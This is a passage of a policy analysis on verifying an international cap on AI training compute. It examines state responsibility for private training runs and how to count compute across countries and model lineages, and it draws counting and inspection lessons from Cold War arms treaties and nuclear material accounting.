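Under general international law, a private company's training run is not normally an act of any state. The main rules are in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted that year. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state commits a wrong if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of government bodies at every level is attributable to the state, even when they exceed their authority. If a national laboratory ignored its instructions and trained past the cap, its state would be in breach.

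By default, a private company's conduct is not an act of the state. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary on the articles that nationality or incorporation alone does not make it one. The main exception, in Article 8, is for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The state's control has to extend to the conduct in question. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because heavy subsidies and general influence did not amount to effective control of their operations. A war-crimes tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups, but that test still required the state to help plan and supervise, as well as provide money and equipment.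 Under either test, a government that gives a company cheap chips does not count as having trained the company's model, but one whose ministry orders and directs a particular run probably does.

A state is also not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company seized property, and the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A treaty that barred only "the parties" from training above the cap would therefore not cover many state-owned developers and almost all private ones.

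The rule on aid or assistance, Article 16, does little to fill this gap. It covers a state that helps another *state* commit a wrong, so renting chips to a private firm is outside it. If A's defence ministry did the training, B could be responsible for supplying the chips, but only if three conditions were met:

- B knew the circumstances that made the run illegal.
- B meant to help with the run, and its help contributed significantly.
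- The same obligation bound B too.

C would not be responsible under this article for an ordinary open release, since it did not know about the later run or intend to help with it.

### A duty to control private developers

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to control a private company. The International Court of Justice has applied this idea since its first judgment on the merits, in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The International Law Commission notes that another state appears to have laid the mines, but that nobody suggested this reduced Albania's responsibility.

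This duty is usually one of due diligence, which means the state must make a serious effort. In a 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside the River Uruguay, the Court explained that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance against public and private operators. A government that wrote the cap into its criminal code but never inspected a data centre would not meet this standard.

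The most recent major statement of the principle is the Court's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, delivered in July 2025. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) concludes that both treaties and customary law (rules that arise from general state practice) require states to act with due diligence and do their utmost to limit climate change. According to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emissions, even though the emissions themselves are not acts of the state. Training compute has the same structure, because private companies do the training and governments have the power to license and inspect it.

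Due diligence has two drawbacks as a standard for a cap. First, it may demand less of some countries than of others. The American Society of International Law quotes the Court as tying the climate duty to states' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". If a cap worked the same way, developers would have a reason to rent chips where governments had the least capacity to inspect. Second, the standard concerns effort, so a government that inspected properly but was deceived would not breach it, even if someone trained a model above the cap.

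The wording by Scher and colleagues leaves open how much a state must do. In one article, each party "prohibits and prevents" development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. In another, a party agrees "to not permit" runs above the limits. A duty to prevent something can be a duty of result, which a state breaches when the event occurs, under Article 14 of the Commission's text. "Not permit" is closer to due diligence, because a state can hardly permit a run that nobody could have discovered.

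A treaty could use both standards. A host state should answer for the result at registered chip clusters, where it has inspectors and records. Due diligence would be fairer for small unmonitored clusters and for companies training abroad, which a government has far less power to watch.

### The model of space law

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The International Law Commission allows special undertakings like this to replace the general rule on private conduct. With a similar clause in a compute treaty, nobody would have to prove that a government had directed a company's training run.

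Article VI does not define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state, so it would not by itself settle the choice between A and B. Later space treaties deal with this by separating liability from registration. Under the 1972 liability convention, the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used can all be liable for damage the object causes. But under the 1975 registration convention, they must agree on one of them to register it.

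Responsibility for a training run could be divided the same way. B would report the run to the treaty's technical body, because it hosts the chips. A would report instead if the run were spread over several hosts or took place in a country outside the treaty. A would also have to require its firms to declare all their training abroad, so that a run split into ten small shares would be counted as one. C would register the original model's total compute and keep the evidence for it.

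In the example, B's inspectors would look up the model, find that 7 × 10^22 FLOP remained under the cap, and refuse a run of 9 × 10^22. If B did not check and A did not supervise its firm, each would have breached its own duty. Under the Commission's Article 47, one state's responsibility does not shrink because another is also responsible. The 9 × 10^22 operations would still count only once toward the model's total.

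C would not be in breach, since its developer stayed within the cap. The treaty has to make this explicit by forbidding any run that takes a lineage over the limit. Article 15 covers a wrong made up of several acts and places the breach at the act that completes it, but it assumes that one state committed all the acts, whereas here C's developer carried out the first and A's firm the second.

Few governments could prove that an illegal training run had cost them money, so compensation would seldom matter. But under Article 48, if an obligation protects the common interest of a group of states, any member of the group can demand that a breach stop. A cap would be such an obligation, so any party could ask A and B to halt the run.

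### Entering the run once in national accounts

Double counting is a bigger problem if the treaty also gives each country a yearly compute allowance. Counting all compute against the host country's allowance would be simple, but a small country with many data centres could use up its allowance on foreign customers. It might then want those customers' compute counted against their home states instead.

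The Paris Agreement on climate change has a method for transfers like this. Under Article 6, one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. To stop both from claiming the same cut, they make a "corresponding adjustment", in which the seller adds the amount to its emissions balance and the buyer subtracts it. If two countries each emit 100 million tonnes and one sells the other a cut of 10 million, the seller reports 110 million and the buyer reports 90 million, so the total stays at 200 million.

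For compute, the host state would subtract the foreign firm's operations and the home state would add them. Suppose chips in A perform 2.00 × 10^24 training operations in a year and chips in B perform 5.00 × 10^24, including 9 × 10^22 for the foreign firm.

| Method | A's total | B's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count by location | 2.00 × 10^24 | 5.00 × 10^24 | 7.00 × 10^24 |
| A adds its firm's work abroad, and B makes no change | 2.09 × 10^24 | 5.00 × 10^24 | 7.09 × 10^24 |
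| B leaves out foreign customers, and A makes no change | 2.00 × 10^24 | 4.91 × 10^24 | 6.91 × 10^24 |
| Corresponding adjustment | 2.09 × 10^24 | 4.91 × 10^24 | 7.00 × 10^24 |

Under Paris rules, the countries involved must authorise a transfer. A compute treaty should similarly count the operations against the host state until the home state accepts them in writing. Otherwise B could deduct compute for a customer whose government did not know about it or had not joined the treaty.

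An adjustment should never change a model's own total. If responsibility for 9 × 10^22 FLOP moved from B to A, the modified model's total would still be 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, which breaches the lineage cap. B should also keep its duty to inspect its chips.

### Models made before the treaty

Under Article 13 of the Centre for International Law's text, a state cannot breach an obligation that did not yet bind it. Training that finished before the treaty bound the state is therefore not a breach, however large it was. But the treaty's rules for allowing new training can still take that earlier compute into account.

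The draft treats these older models as already pre-trained, which limits further training to 10^23 FLOP a run. Scher and colleagues explain that many of them have openly released weights. Governments can't stop people from using weights already in circulation, but they can stop large modifications, which still need many chips. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, confirms that people could continue training these models up to that limit.

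Safety is another reason for a low limit, though nobody has shown that 10^23 FLOP is the right one. A developer that adds 10^23 FLOP to a strong model starts near the frontier, while one that trains a new model with the same compute starts from scratch. MIRI thinks current frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, and Scher and colleagues worry about new methods that make much better use of fine-tuning compute.

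For an old model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as gpt-oss-120B, the limit allows one run to add 2 per cent more compute. An ordinary lineage cap would allow no addition, since the model is already at five times the cap. The exception is reasonable if it is used only once.

The draft does not guarantee that, because its limit applies to each *run*. MIRI's summary refers to training old models "up to" the limit, which could mean one allowance for each model. Suppose the old model passes through five countries, with two firms in each, and every firm trains it twice, always starting from the latest version. Those 20 runs could add up to 20 times the limit if it applies to each run, but no more than the limit itself if each model gets one allowance.

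| Who receives the allowance of 10^23 FLOP | Most compute the firms can add | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Each firm | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Each country | 5 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| The lineage, once | 1 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

Only the last option limits the finished model. It need not be unfair to latecomers, because any firm could go back to the original weights and use the full 10^23 on its own branch rather than compete for one shared quota.

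The draft is also oddly strict on smaller old models. Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10^23 FLOP on an unfinished model when the treaty takes effect and needs another 4 × 10^23 to complete it. The total would be below the cap, but finishing the model in one run would break the post-training limit. The developer could start a new model and, with approval, use 9 × 10^23 FLOP on it. Or it could split the remaining work into four runs of 10^23, which the wording seems to allow. A better limit for old models would be:

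Limit on total compute = the higher of 10^24 and (compute before the treaty + 10^23)

The unfinished model could then reach a total of 10^24 FLOP, and the 5 × 10^24 FLOP model could reach 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, no matter how many runs, firms or countries took part.

Developers would still have a reason to rush large models out before the treaty took effect, and MIRI imagines a delay of one to two years. Governments could limit this by closing the list of old models on the day they sign. Training would remain legal between signature and entry into force, but a model finished in that period would not get the extra 10^23 FLOP. Each entry on the list would need a fingerprint of the model's weights, so nobody could later pass off a new model as an old one.

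### Models from countries outside the treaty

How much the treaty could control open-weight models depends heavily on whether China joins. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's own comparison placed its MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which also come from Chinese companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is American. The draft by Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China as its leading members, so the developers of all these models would be under a member government. Without China, many of the best open-weight models available for further training would come from outside the treaty.

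A treaty creates no obligations for a country that hasn't consented to it. If a developer in such a country trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP after the treaty began and released the weights, its government would not breach the cap. The draft would then let a firm in a member state add up to 10^23 FLOP in a run, because its definition of post-training covers any model that has finished pre-training, wherever that happened. A lineage cap would forbid the firm from training the model at all. The allowance for old models should not apply to such a model, or companies could have their largest models trained abroad and finish them at home.

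The lineage rule requires a figure for the foreign model's total training compute, which its developer may refuse to give. Inspectors could estimate it from the published parameter count and token count. If the developer had published neither, they could treat the model as over the cap until someone showed otherwise. This would sometimes exclude a small, harmless model, but a firm could usually choose another.

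Location is the more useful rule when the *developer* comes from outside the treaty. The draft bans most sales of AI chips to non-members but lets them rent chips in member states under monitoring. The host state would have to report any training run on those chips and apply the cap, whatever the customer's nationality. Scher and colleagues suggest that, if this proved too weak, members could also stop renting chips to non-members or block their access to AI models.

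Nationality matters more in the reverse case, when a company from a member state rents chips in a non-member state. No inspector can enter that data centre, so the company's home government would have to forbid the run and check the company's contracts, payments and staff. That government could not easily stop a company that moved its whole business abroad.

Customary law might bind non-members, but not to a numerical cap. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, another law firm's summary, the Court found that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border environmental harm. Someone could argue that dangerous AI training calls for a similar duty. No court has accepted that argument, and the complaining states would have to show that the training itself risked serious harm, not just that a model had used more than 10^24 FLOP.

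## What arms treaties teach about counting rules

Agreeing on which state is responsible for a training run does little good if the states disagree about the run's size. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem for decades, because neither could fully observe the weapons the other had agreed to limit. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Similarly, a visitor to a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are calculating.

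### One test counts for the whole type

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. It also set lower limits for some kinds of weapon, including 820 launchers per side for land-based missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

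Satellite images could not show whether a missile in its silo had one warhead or several, but flight tests were easier to watch. Under the agreed statements in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), a missile counted as having multiple warheads if its type had ever flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, even if it had also flown with one. Every launcher of a type tested for launching such missiles counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles.

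*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* described the problem to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976. Two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, had 180 launchers of the type Americans associated with the SS-19, a multiple-warhead missile. Some of them held an older missile, the SS-11, but American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators said that most held missiles without multiple warheads, and asked for the two fields to be treated as a special case. The final treaty counted every launcher at both fields as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles. If the Soviet claim was true and the number of launchers hadn't changed, at least 91 were counted wrongly, taking up 11 per cent of the limit of 820.

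A government could exempt aircraft from the counting rule by making them visibly different from those that counted. The Soviet Union, for example, had 31 tankers built on the same airframe as one of its heavy bombers. It agreed to give them observable features showing that they could not do a bomber's job, so that they would not count.

SALT II never entered into force, though both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations such as a second new type of land-based missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

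The equivalent rule for compute would count all of an operator's clusters of a given design as training clusters once the operator had trained a model on one of them. Ten identical clusters of 1,000 H100s each would then count as about 10^25 operations a month at 40 per cent utilisation, even if nine were used only to answer customers' questions. That is much too harsh for ordinary use, but it could be the default for an operator that refuses inspection. The operator could avoid it, as with the tankers, by building clusters that visibly lack something needed for training, such as fast links between machines. Slow links would be a less reliable sign than a missing bomb bay, since developers have learned to train over them.

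### Attributed warheads and planned discounts

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. According to NTI's *START I Treaty*, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number, rather than counting warheads one by one. For a new type, the number was the most warheads it had carried in a flight test. A simulated release during a test also counted as a warhead.

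Many new types also had a minimum that depended on throw-weight, which is roughly the load a missile can deliver:

Minimum warheads = 40 per cent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down

Under the 40 per cent rule, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 120 kilograms would count as having at least three warheads, even if it had only ever flown with one. For a fundamentally new design, a joint commission had to agree whether the rule applied. Until the commission agreed, the missile counted as having the highest number of warheads it had been tested with.

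A compute treaty could attribute utilisation in much the same way. If a developer once reached 45 per cent on a type of cluster, even in a short benchmark that produced no model, every undocumented hour on that type would count at 45 per cent. The 1,000-chip month used earlier would then come to 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. A minimum of 20 per cent, the bottom of the usual range, would stop a developer from claiming that busy chips had done almost nothing. For an unfamiliar training method, inspectors could count every operation until the treaty's technical body agreed on a better rule.

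START I let each side lower the warhead counts attributed to some existing missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. But for most types, lowering the count by more than two warheads per missile meant destroying the platform that held the warheads and fitting a new one. Land-based missiles of the same type with different counts could not share a base, so inspectors never had to tell them apart. An operator that wanted a cluster counted at a lower rate could likewise be required to remove equipment and keep the cluster at a different site from full-rate clusters of the same design.

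The treaty's counting rules were much more lenient for bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although each could carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry up to 16. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead. The cruise-missile discount alone could leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted. Both governments knowingly accepted this, largely because bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

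A planned discount could also steer developers towards safer arrangements. Suppose training at sites with resident inspectors counted at half rate towards a developer's yearly budget. A budget of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then allow 4 × 10^24 FLOP at those sites. The discount should not apply to the cap on a lineage, because it would let a developer put twice the permitted compute into one model.

### Counting the warheads on board

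The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had almost no counting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia had wanted definitions and counting rules like those in the START treaties. The final text only required each side to cut its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and each government counted in its own way.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and brought back detailed rules. Both sides now counted the warheads actually on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host country told visiting inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at a base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

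Under New START, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting the weapons on board would have given a total close to zero. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* objected that, with this rule, the treaty might not reduce the number of usable warheads.

The table shows how each of the three treaties would count the same hypothetical American force. The force has 100 missiles that each carry four warheads, though their type was tested with eight, and 50 bombers that can each carry 20 long-range cruise missiles.

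| Treaty | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (launchers and bombers) | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| START I (attributed warheads) | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| New START (counted warheads) | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Weapons the force could deliver with its bombers loaded | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

Counting this force under New START's rules instead of START I's would lower its total by 65 per cent without removing a single weapon. An American fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, describes the treaty's warhead limit as 74 per cent lower than the 1991 START I limit, but the two limits count different things. Comparisons between compute limits can mislead in the same way. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that counts only weight updates may allow more training than a higher cap that counts all compute.

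New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It also stopped exchanging data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both sides said they still observed the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

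No treaty has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In September the Kremlin said that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Their statement gave no timetable for talks on nuclear risks and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*).

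An actual count is hard to confirm once inspectors leave, but other countries can still count by type from a distance because they need to watch only launchers and flight tests. A compute treaty could therefore use both methods. Inspectors would normally count from logs, but if a government suspended inspections, all its registered chips would count as training at the attributed rate until inspectors returned. A country with 100,000 H100s would add about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month to its count at 45 per cent utilisation. This rule would pressure only a government that still wanted to remain in the treaty.

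### Tolerance for honest error

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to a compute cap, because it limited the size of each underground nuclear test. The limit, 150 kilotons (as powerful as 150,000 tons of TNT), was partly political. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a member of one delegation recalls that the negotiators left the number to their leaders, and that a limit that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries.

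Measuring yield turned out to be harder than choosing the limit. Each side estimated the yield of the other's explosions from seismic waves, but the strength of the waves also depends on the rock and the water in it. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and one test site transmits waves well enough to add 0.35 to every reading, a 150-kiloton test there will look like one of about 440 kilotons unless analysts correct for the difference. Many seismologists thought that the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, raised readings by roughly that much compared with Nevada. Others took the high readings as evidence of cheating, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violations.

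The usual range of chip utilisation, 20 to 60 per cent, leaves inspectors with an error of the same size.

Even the country conducting a test could not be certain of its yield in advance. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon expected to produce 145 kilotons that turns out stronger. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The understanding, printed in full in the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, does not say how large a "slight" breach could be. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

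A compute treaty could adopt this tolerance and set a numerical limit, such as one breach of up to 3 per cent per country each year. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the extra compute would lower a model's prediction error by only about 0.15 per cent. Breaches are harder to excuse in training than in nuclear testing, because a developer can stop a run at any step, while nobody can stop an explosion before it passes 150 kilotons. The tolerance should therefore cover errors discovered afterwards, such as a faulty counter, but not a developer's decision to let a run go past the cap.

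Neither government ratified the treaty for many years, though from 1976 both said they would observe the limit. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these Joint Verification Experiments led to ratification in 1990. A new protocol allowed on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it also allowed hydrodynamic measurement, in which a cable buried near the explosion records how fast the shock wave spreads. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test by the time the treaty entered into force that December.

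Joint experiments would be far easier with chips. Inspectors from both sides could watch 1,000 H100s train a model of known size for an hour and compare the chip counters with the formula. At 40 per cent utilisation this would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.14 per cent of the example cap, and they could repeat it at every large site. The protocol's practice of measuring more closely as a test approaches the limit would also work for compute. With thresholds at the same fractions of the cap, inspectors would visit runs planned above 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP and take their own measurements above 3.3 × 10^23. A compute treaty also needs some checks well below those levels, because a developer can combine small runs.

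### Explosions close together

The 1974 treaty covered only weapon tests, not explosions for digging canals or releasing natural gas. The two countries limited those in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976. They set the same 150-kiloton limit for individual peaceful explosions because, as the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* explains, the technology of a peaceful device is not essentially different from that of a weapon. The same reasoning counts against exempting training for a good purpose from a compute cap, since a model trained for medical research may also be able to do other things.

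Some projects needed several explosions at once, and their seismic signals could overlap. The treaty defined a group as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that could be joined by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. A group's combined yield was limited to 150 kilotons, or to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could identify and measure every explosion in it. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988, two years before the treaty entered into force, so no inspection team had to apply the group rule.

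Distance matters little for computation, as the discussion of split training runs explained, but the higher limit for separately measured explosions is worth copying. An earlier example described a developer that trained four models in one year. Under a similar rule, those models would count together as 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and breach the cap, unless inspectors could confirm from the weights and logs that they were unrelated. If inspectors confirmed this, each model would count separately, up to a combined limit of 10^25 FLOP. This rule would give the developer a reason to keep good records, and inspectors would not have to prove that the runs were connected.

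### Ships designed around a definition

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Britain and the United States needed ships that could cross oceans, and did not want to give up guns or armour to carry fuel. The treaty's limit for a battleship was 35,000 tons. The British battleship *Nelson* weighed about 33,000 tons by this measure and about 38,000 fully loaded.

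Other clauses had a stronger effect on design. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the major navies were soon building cruisers almost exactly that size. A ship had to weigh more than 10,000 tons to count as an aircraft carrier, so Japan designed a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons. Its builders then added a second hangar, which made it heavier and dangerously unstable. A new treaty closed that gap in 1930.

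Governments could add 3,000 tons to existing battleships and battlecruisers for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States was converting two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, which were limited to 33,000 tons each, and it applied the allowance to them too. The finished carriers displaced about 36,000 tons but remained officially listed at 33,000.

The drafter of a compute cap should expect the same behaviour from developers. An exclusion does little harm if the excluded item adds nothing to the model. Leaving out recomputation, for example, may lead developers to buy chips with less memory, but it won't make their models stronger. The distillation loophole is more serious because it leaves out compute that does make a model stronger, much like leaving the guns out of a battleship's weight. Small allowances, such as those suggested earlier for maintenance and safety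 training, should come with a list of the models that can use them. Otherwise developers will apply them to new models, as the Americans did with their carriers.

### Where compute differs from missiles

AI chips are harder to track than missiles, which are few, large and slow to build. SALT II would have covered at most 4,800 launchers and bombers on the two sides together, mostly in silos, submarines and airfields that satellites could watch, and each side promised not to conceal them deliberately. Chips number in the millions, and a million H100s could be divided into 62,500 groups of 16, each just small enough to stay outside the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. Unlike a missile, which is useless in pieces, a training run can also be split among a thousand sites.

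Training leaves little for outsiders to measure. Seismometers in other countries detect an underground nuclear explosion within minutes, but chips look the same after a training run as before it. The run leaves a file of weights, which the developer can copy or hide. Unlike destroying a missile, which removes it for good, deleting one copy of a model doesn't show whether others remain.

A crude count would also do more harm with chips than with missiles. Missiles have no everyday use, so a government loses little when a treaty counts all of its missiles as fully loaded. But people can use the chips that train a model to serve customers or forecast the weather too, and a rule that counted every chip as if it were training a model would stop work that the treaty permits.

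Arms negotiators also had more time. The test-ban treaty took 16 years to get from signature to an agreed method of measurement, but bombs were not becoming three times as efficient every year, as Scher and colleagues assume training methods are. If that assumption is right, a compute cap needs its measurement rules in place on the day it takes effect.

One advantage of compute is that only a few companies make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. This makes it possible to inventory chips, though not past calculations.

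### A ledger of chip-hours

The closest parallel to such an inventory is nuclear material accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. Like chips, this material has many permitted uses and comes in any quantity. Each plant keeps a ledger and measures its stock at regular intervals:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

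The result is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than those errors can explain.

A data centre could keep a similar ledger:

Unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − training − inference − idle time and repairs

Suppose the 1,000 H100s have 720,000 chip-hours in a month. The operator logs 500,000 for training, 150,000 for answering customers and 60,000 for idle time and repairs, which leaves 10,000 unexplained. At 40 per cent utilisation, the operator could have used those hours for 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP of undeclared training, or 1.4 per cent of the example cap.

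The same percentage error is more serious at a larger site. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a 1 per cent error in the annual total would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month. A 1 per cent error is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors at large sites would need ledgers accurate to well under 1 per cent, or other evidence.

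The IAEA supplements its ledgers with seals and cameras, and data centres could use both to show that nobody had moved chips or changed the cables between them. Inspectors can also look for patterns over time. Honest measurement errors tend to cancel out from month to month, so if the records were off by 10,000 chip-hours in the same direction every month, inspectors would need an explanation long before the total was enough for a large training run.

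If nuclear records look wrong, inspectors can often weigh and sample the material again. In 2003 Japan announced that its older plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation, and further analysis reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Nobody can measure a chip-hour again once it has passed. Inspectors can recount the chips and repeat part of a declared calculation, but if the logs from the time are missing or false, they may never find out what the chips did.

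## Choosing between a complete count and one that can be checked

Developers can move work to any activity that a treaty's definition of training compute leaves out. But for each activity the definition includes, inspectors need evidence of how much computation it took, and often only the developer has that evidence. In the example project, a count of weight updates leaves out the computation the teacher model used to generate a trillion tokens. Including that computation requires logs that may belong to another company and date from before the project began.

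### The example project under each rule set

The table applies the main rule sets to the example project. The broadest is the causal-history rule described earlier. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, sets out a version in which the count stops only where a person significantly changed the input.

| Rule set | Total | Under the limit? | Readings the text leaves open |
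|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 9.3 × 10^23 | Yes | With rollouts, if they contribute "directly": 9.8 × 10^23, still legal |
| European Commission, cumulative | 1.38 × 10^24 | No | With grader passes: 1.43 × 10^24. If the developer publishes the synthetic data first: 9.8 × 10^23 (legal), or 1.03 × 10^24 with grader passes |
| Casper and colleagues, exempt open teacher | 1.93 × 10^24 | No | If an auditor accepts the grader as purely a safety measure: 1.88 × 10^24 |
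| Casper and colleagues, any other teacher | 1.39 × 10^25 | No | If the developer only bought a closed teacher's answers, the teacher's training may not count: 1.93 × 10^24 |
| Causal history | 1.34 × 10^25 | No | With recomputation and abandoned branches: 1.39 × 10^25. If people significantly edited the teacher's text: 1.03 × 10^24 |
| Draft treaty, pre-training (limit 10^24) | 9.0 × 10^23 | Yes | With abandoned branches: 1.1 × 10^24. With recomputation: 1.2 × 10^24. With synthetic data: 1.3 × 10^24. Each is a breach |
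| Draft treaty, post-training (limit 10^23) | 8 × 10^22 | Yes | Without rollouts: 3 × 10^22. With grader passes: 1.3 × 10^23, a breach |

Recomputation is a problem for the draft treaty because Scher and colleagues define FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done". Recomputation repeats forward passes, and the chips perform those operations each time, so an inspector could count them. Abandoned branches might also count, as part of a "large-scale hyperparameter search".

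This project exceeds the cap under all of the broader rules, but the size of the breach depends on which one is used. That difference would matter to a developer trying to comply. If every item were cut by the same proportion, the project would have to shrink by 28 per cent to fit under the cap by the Commission's rules (without grader passes), and by 48 per cent by those of Casper and colleagues with an open teacher.

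### What each kind of evidence reveals

Inspectors have to get closer to the developer to find some activities than others. The table runs from evidence that outsiders can collect to evidence that depends on the developer's own people.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it reveals of the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | The most computation a site could have done | Nothing about separate activities |
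| Power and network measurements | When large-scale training took place | Pre-training, abandoned branches and recomputation, mixed together |
| Workload logs | Which job used which chips, and for how long | Reinforcement-learning updates, rollouts, grader passes and separate branches |
| Training code | Which calculations each job performed | How much of the work was recomputation |
| Provenance records | Where the weights and data came from | The teacher, its training and the text it generated |
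| Staff testimony | Why the developer did the work | Whether a dataset or abandoned branch served this model |

The narrowest definition is not the easiest to check, because excluding an activity can take as much evidence as including it. Abandoned branches and recomputation look like any other training from outside, so power and network measurements would cover the full 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. To get the pre-training figure of 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would need logs to subtract the branches and code to subtract the recomputation.

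Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data requires records that sensors at the developer's site can't replace, because the model that generated the data may have run somewhere else. Leaving that compute out of the count requires no evidence.

### Finding and tracking chips

Every other check depends on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgements and do not come from a trial. The cluster of 1,000 H100s in the earlier examples, which could pre-train the example model in under a month, is of the size they are unsure about.

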